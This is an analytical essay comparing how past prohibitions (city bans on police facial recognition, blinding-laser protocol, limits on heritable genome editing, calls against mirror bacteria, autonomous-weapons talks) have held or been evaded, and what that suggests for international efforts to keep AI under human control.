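Other institutions, often with much weaker powers, have tried to rule out a practice or capability sooner than the EU did with nudification apps. Some of their decisions have lasted for decades, but one American state abandoned its ban after a year.

### Police facial recognition in American cities

In May 2019, San Francisco's elected Board of Supervisors prohibited the city's departments, including its police, from using facial recognition. It was the first American city to do so, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban*. The ban covered only the city's use of an existing technology, so companies could still develop and sell the software, and police in the next county could still use it.

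*San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* (Mehrotra, 2019) reports a concern that some new surveillance tools might be too intrusive. *Slowing Down Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (Rutgers Policy Lab, 2026) lists privacy, civil liberties and accuracy as the city's reasons for the ban. Accuracy is the only one of these that testers can measure, so tests played a small part in the decision.

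Tests mattered more when police gave up software that predicts crime. Chicago dropped a list of people it considered likely to be involved in violence after independent evaluators found little evidence that the list reduced crime. Los Angeles ended two prediction programmes after critical audits. Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing because officials feared that software trained on old police records would repeat past patterns of enforcement. Santa Cruz would have to repeal its ban before it could buy a better product, whereas Chicago and Los Angeles face no such barrier.

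About 18 cities had banned police use of facial recognition by the end of 2020, and five more did so in 2021. None followed in 2022 or 2023, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*, and some places repealed or loosened their bans. Virginia ended its ban on local police use in July 2022, a year after approving it. Vermont, which had a near-total ban, made an exception for investigating child sex crimes, according to Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022). Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022) attributes the retreat to a surge in crime and more lobbying by developers.

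In New Orleans, police reported 67% more homicides over two years than over the previous two. The mayor pressed the city council to loosen a ban on facial recognition that it had approved when crime was low. In July 2022 the council voted 4 to 2 to let police use the software for 39 violent crimes with a judge's approval (Insurance Journal's *New Orleans Mayor OKs Facial Recognition Use for Cops* (2022)). The privacy objection was as good as it had been two years earlier, but voters and councillors were now weighing it against a more urgent worry about crime.

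Some police forces got around bans on facial recognition. San Francisco's police asked other forces to run at least five searches for them, according to a Washington Post investigation described in Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. The city's former district attorney, Chesa Boudin, said, "Police are using it but not saying they are using it." SFist's *Report SFPD Skirting SF's Facial Recognition Ban by Just Farming Requests Out* (2024) asked whether the ban had been a sham all along. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition Despite Bans* (2021) had already described this weakness.

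San Francisco's voters then loosened the rules themselves in March 2024 by approving Proposition E, which allows police to fly drones equipped with facial recognition. A public vote is a legitimate way to relax a ban. But when police quietly send photographs to a neighbouring force, they make the ban ineffective while it remains law, and voters who don't know about this cannot easily object.

The most serious evasion was in New Orleans, where the 2022 ordinance forbade police to use facial recognition for surveillance. Project NOLA, a private non-profit run by a former police officer, has equipped the city with more than 200 facial recognition cameras, according to *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025). It sent police live alerts when someone on a watchlist passed a camera. Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, writes that police used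 the system secretly for two years and that it contributed to dozens of arrests.

In 2025 the council considered an ordinance to authorise the system but did not pass it. Emails that a privacy researcher obtained show that officers were still sending photographs to Project NOLA that November, months after the police had supposedly paused the arrangement. The department dismissed complaints, saying that such requests were not a "use" of facial recognition. Stanley works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against live face recognition, and acknowledges having no proof that the practice continued after November.

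City councils can also move towards prohibition. In November 2026, San Diego's council voted to remove its licence-plate cameras after several members changed their minds. Hindmon and Rusch (2026), in *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*, cite growing concern about privacy and abuse by the police.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They rejected one use of AI but did not forbid anyone to develop it. The Soviet Union had already partly automated nuclear launches in the 1980s by building Perimeter, a system for sending launch orders if an attack had killed the country's leaders, although officers in a bunker still had a role.

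Testing played no visible part in the statement. Neither president needed to know how often a machine would launch by mistake before deciding that a machine should not choose whether to launch.

The statement is not a treaty. It defines no terms, provides for no inspections, and does not legally bind either president's successors. Outsiders cannot tell whether the two governments are honouring it, because both keep their launch procedures secret. The statement also sets no limit on how much a human may rely on a machine. If software indicates that an attack is almost certainly under way and that ten minutes remain to respond, the president still makes the decision, but has little information beyond the software's estimate.

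Even so, there is good reason to expect both countries to keep the promise, because a leader who handed the launch decision to a machine would give up power over the most important order a head of state can give.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have had much less success with autonomous weapons, which can identify and attack targets with little or no human involvement. They have discussed the subject for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

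The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed opening negotiations on rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules.

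*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed in its last days. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Its supporters gradually gave up the word "protocol" and then the requirement that the result be binding. At about 2 a.m. on the last day, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

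The conference therefore decided to continue the talks until 2028 and left open whether any outcome will be binding. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called this a significant achievement in a divided world. It may be one diplomatically, but it does not require any government to give up a weapon. Activists say some armed drones that can choose and strike targets on their own have already been used in war. Each government decides for itself whether to build more while the talks continue.

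Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia joined either treaty. Such agreements can also weaken when members feel threatened. In 2025, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, moved to leave the landmine treaty.

### Why a legal review cannot ban a weapon

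Governments that oppose a new treaty often say that existing law is enough, provided states check their weapons against it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

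An Article 36 review is a compliance test. Reviewers examine a weapon and its intended use, and report whether they comply with existing law. Because the law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, reviewers could measure how often an autonomous drone mistakes a farmer carrying a spade for a soldier carrying a rifle, and reject the drone if it does so too often. But no treaty specifically forbids a machine to choose a human target, so a drone that made the distinction reliably could pass, even if most people thought no machine should make that choice.

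Some lawyers would give reviewers more discretion through the Martens clause, an old principle repeated in Additional Protocol I. Under the clause, people remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties don't cover. A reviewer might use it to reject a weapon that most people find abhorrent, but governments dispute whether the clause can outlaw a weapon by itself. Each government also reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, so a reviewer who read the clause broadly would bind at most one country.

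In 1988, US Army lawyers reviewed lasers intended for use against people. They concluded that the weapons were lawful, even though they could blind soldiers, because blindness was no worse than other injuries that the law allowed soldiers to inflict. This was a defensible reading of the law at the time, but governments changed the law seven years later.

### Blinding laser weapons

In October 1995, members of the same convention that now hosts the talks on autonomous weapons adopted a protocol on blinding lasers, also by consensus. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross had spent years campaigning for it. The protocol forbids members to use lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, or to transfer them to anyone. It does not forbid members to develop or keep them, and it does not cover accidental blinding by lasers used for other military purposes, such as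 measuring distance.

The technology existed, but armies did not yet depend on it. A Chinese manufacturer was offering a portable laser that could damage eyes at long range. The US Army was developing one too, but cancelled it the same month the protocol was adopted. The US government had opposed a ban until shortly before the conference.

Medical evidence helped persuade governments. The Red Cross brought together eye doctors, psychiatrists and military experts, who explained that surgeons could do little for a retina burned by a laser and that sudden blindness was unusually hard to adapt to. Governments still had to decide that blinding people deliberately was unacceptable in a war where soldiers could lawfully shoot one another.

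The negotiators also needed a measurable definition of permanent blindness. They chose vision loss that has no prospect of recovery and leaves a person seeing worse than 20/200 with both eyes. Someone with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet away to read what most people can read from 200. The figure comes from an ordinary eye test, which became significant here because of the decision to ban the weapon.

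The ban on blinding laser weapons appears to have held for 31 years, while lasers have become much cheaper and more powerful. Lasers have reportedly been aimed at pilots, but there is no confirmed case of an army using such a weapon in battle. Reviewers under Article 36 can now reject one because they have a rule to apply.

### Heritable human genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that a child is born with the change and can pass it on. European governments prohibited it well before anyone could do it precisely. The Oviedo Convention, a 1997 Council of Europe treaty on medicine and human rights, forbids interventions that aim to alter the genes of a patient's descendants. CRISPR, which made editing cheap and fairly accurate, arrived in 2012.

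In December 2015, an international summit of scientists and ethicists said it would be irresponsible to proceed with heritable human gene editing until researchers had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. The Statement on Superintelligence made the same two demands ten years later. Also in December 2015, the US Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of edited embryos. The ban is part of a yearly spending law, so it lapses unless Congress renews it. A House subcommittee left it out of a draft in 2019, and the full committee restored it within weeks.

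Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed the policies of 106 countries in 2020 and found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and none expressly permitted it. Far fewer countries had banned editing embryos in the laboratory, and 11 allowed it. Most governments with a policy had therefore banned this use of embryo editing but left scientists free to develop the ability to do it.

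One scientist is known to have broken the rule. In November 2018, He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A third child was born the next year. Chinese rules already forbade the procedure, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

He Jiankui tested the gene-edited embryos for unintended changes before deciding to implant them. Critics found the tests poor, but many also thought no test would have justified the experiment, partly because the edit was unnecessary. The father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent him from passing on the virus by washing his sperm.

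A legislature can also lift part of a ban. British law forbids implanting embryos with altered DNA, but in 2015 Parliament made an exception for a technique that replaces faulty mitochondria, small cell structures with a little DNA of their own. Researchers had studied the technique's safety for years, and the government had consulted the public. A regulator approves each patient, and doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births in 2025. This is one of the few cases in which politicians banned something, looked at new evidence and openly relaxed the ban.

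The remaining limits are coming under commercial pressure. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study heritable editing and said it would not go ahead unless the technique proved safe. That promise covers safety, the first of the summit's two conditions, but not the second, society's agreement.

### Mirror life and the British proposal

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that its natural predators might not be able to digest it. It could then spread widely through people, animals and plants.

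A group of scientists asked that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would be safe. This is the clearest recent attempt to rule something out before anyone can make it. The scientists thought that creating mirror bacteria would take at least ten years. They inferred the danger from what biologists know about immunity and ecology. Nobody could test a mirror bacterium without first creating one, which they wanted to avoid.

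Some of the 38 researchers had been working towards mirror cells and stopped. They made this decision for their own laboratories, but could only call for restraint elsewhere because they had no authority over other laboratories or their funders. At a conference in Manchester in September 2025, researchers disagreed about how far to extend the restriction. The hardest case was the mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins. It could help produce drugs that the body breaks down slowly, but it would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell.

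On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked nations to support the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails: human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and AI that serves the public good.

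A warning from the UK's AI Security Institute prompted Burnham's call. The Institute told him that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, though it was highly uncertain about this. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the Institute saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems. Evidence from testing therefore helped put the subject on the agenda, partly by showing how little the tests could guarantee.

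Burnham had not decided that any capability should not exist, and did not claim to have. In the transcript that the MP Liam Byrne published (*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026), Burnham described his statement to a parliamentary committee as the start of a new conversation. To become a decision, the principle that "humans must retain control" would need to specify what developers may not do, which developers it binds, and what happens to one that disobeys. It might forbid AI systems to design their successors without approval, or it might only require a working off switch, and governments could sign the first version while meaning the second.

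| Case | Who decided | What they restricted | Did it already exist? | Part played by testing | Has it lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition, US cities, from 2019 | Mostly city councils | Use by city departments | Yes | Small, since accuracy was one concern among several | In part: some bans loosened or repealed, others evaded |
| Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 | Two presidents | One use of AI | Partly automated systems did | None visible | Outsiders cannot tell |
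| Autonomous weapons, talks until 2028 | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | Some, according to activists | None in the outcome | There is no ban to keep |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Governments, by consensus | Use and transfer | Yes, but armies did not depend on them | Medical evidence, and an eye test in the definition | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| Heritable genome editing, from 1997 | Legislatures and governments | Starting a pregnancy | Not when the first bans began | Safety is one condition for lifting the limits | Mostly, with one known violator |
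| Mirror life, 2024 | Scientists, for their own laboratories | Creation | No | None on the organism itself | So far, but nobody can yet make it |
| Human control of AI, 2026 | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | Not applicable | Doubts about safety methods prompted the call | There is no agreement to keep |

### What made decisions hold

Circumstances strongly favoured the ban on blinding lasers. Only a few countries were developing the weapons. An army could not have hidden their use for long, because soldiers with burned retinas would soon have seen doctors. Governments acted before generals had built their plans around the technology. Armies also lost little by giving up the weapons, because they still had rifles and lasers that dazzle people temporarily. Since all these advantages were present at once, we cannot tell from this case which mattered most.

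The city bans on facial recognition had almost none of these advantages. Thousands of American police forces can use the technology, and a detective in a city with a ban can send a photograph to one of them in a minute. The suspect may never learn about the search. The software was on sale before most councils voted, and police knew of no other method as quick. When crime rose, the bans began to look harder to justify.

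Acting early helps, as Collingridge's dilemma suggests, but it isn't enough. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons when few existed and still failed to agree. One reason is that armies have no good substitute. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that chooses its own targets doesn't need the link. Couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease, by contrast, can usually have their embryos screened instead of edited, so few patients have pressed for heritable editing.

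He Jiankui's violation became known because he wanted credit for it. A doctor who edited embryos secretly might have gone unnoticed for years, so compliance with the limits on genome editing could be somewhat worse than the record shows.

How well a ban needs to hold depends on what a single violation can do. Suppose each organisation able to break a ban has a 1% chance of doing so in any year, independently of the others. With 500 police forces, at least one violation a year is almost certain (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%). With five laboratories, the chance is about 5% a year but reaches 63% over twenty years (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A city could still protect most of its residents despite an occasional illegal search. But a single release of mirror bacteria might be irreversible, so a ban with the same record as the one on genome editing, one known violator in more than twenty years, could still fail completely.

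Legislators can create some of these advantages. A city could require its police to log every request they make to another force and have an outside auditor publish the totals, which would make evasion much easier to see. It could also bar prosecutors from using evidence from a forbidden search, so that police would gain less by evading the ban. Creating a substitute is harder, and once a technology has spread, legislators have lost the chance to act early.

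Some features of the most capable AI models would help a ban on an ability hold, and others would undermine it. Few companies can train these models, and the data centres they need are hard to hide. But one of these companies could use a forbidden ability internally without anyone outside knowing, and a copy of a model's weights fits on ordinary storage devices. A model that understands software well also has no cheap substitute, and understanding software well is inseparable from being able to find its flaws.

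### Capabilities that nobody chose

Some people doubt that institutions decide whether a capability should exist. They think new capabilities arrive as a by-product of competition and research, and everyone else adapts. Langdon Winner called this habit "technological somnambulism", or sleepwalking. The talks on autonomous weapons fit the description, because armies bought drones while diplomats argued over wording.

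The history of live face recognition in the United States fits it less well. Police in Tampa, Florida, tried the technology in 2001. The ACLU obtained police logs showing that the system had not identified anyone in the police database, and the department admitted that it had already stopped using the system. Stanley writes that this failure helped discredit the technology, and that hardly any American police used it live for the next two decades. Chicago and Detroit bought similar systems but never switched them on, because officials realised how strongly the public would object.

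Most of those cities had no ban, so restraint was the default, and people maintained it through many small decisions. That restraint ended in New Orleans when a former police officer built a private camera network and individual officers chose to use it. The capability arrived through their choices, although nobody with a mandate had authorised it.

The opposite claim is that AI companies decide whether a capability should exist whenever they train a model. A company picks the data, pays for the run and starts it, and its executives can stop it. OpenAI made a decision about a capability when it kept Astra after learning that the model might have reached the "Critical" level. Any company that finds an ability in a test and chooses to keep it has also made a decision.

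The claim is weaker for abilities that nobody foresaw. OpenAI's chief scientist expects transformative new capabilities but admits to not knowing what they will be. A company in that position chooses to accept whatever the training run produces, within some broad range, and is responsible for that choice, much as someone who releases an unfamiliar animal into a forest is responsible for what it eats. But it would be an exaggeration to say the company decided that AI should be able to break a particular cipher.

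Competition also limits what any one company can decide, because its rivals may carry on. Burnham told the committee that even people in the leading laboratories were worried about the pace and wanted governments to intervene. These people have an interest in sounding responsible, and their companies could slow down before any G20 summit. Still, they are right that only governments could make all the companies stop.

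Companies decide which models exist, though often without knowing what those models will do, and no one decides how far the industry as a whole will go. The claim that capabilities arrive by default therefore describes the industry as a whole, even though individual companies make decisions. Those decisions matter more for accountability, because the people who made them could have acted differently and can be asked for their reasons.

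### What would settle whether prior decisions can last

A ban on something nobody wants to do will hold even if it is badly drafted. The informative cases are bans that survive after the banned thing becomes cheap and useful. The protocol on blinding lasers is the best example so far, but its critics can say that armies never wanted those weapons much. Mirror life will be a better test if the tools for building cells improve and drug companies find a profitable use for mirror ribosomes.

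Researchers could also list every prohibition on an AI practice when a legislature adopts it, rather than rely on famous successes and failures, which people remember because they are unusual. For each prohibition, they would record how many organisations could break it, how visible a violation would be and what substitutes exist, then predict whether it will last. Ten years later they would check the predictions, counting both evasion and repeal as failures.

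American cities are the best place to start because there are many of them and their laws differ. If cities that log and audit requests to outside police forces keep their bans through the next rise in crime, while similar cities without audits lose theirs, legislators can make a prior decision last by designing it well. If both groups lose their bans at about the same rate, the design of the law matters less than circumstances outside a council's control.

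The first useful evidence about international agreements should come soon. If G20 members agree on a Manchester Compact in 2027, its text will show whether they chose to ban anything for all developers. The talks on autonomous weapons are due to produce a text by 2028. If Russia and the United States accepted a binding rule and kept it during a war in which breaking it would have helped them, that would be strong evidence that governments can give up a capability they want.
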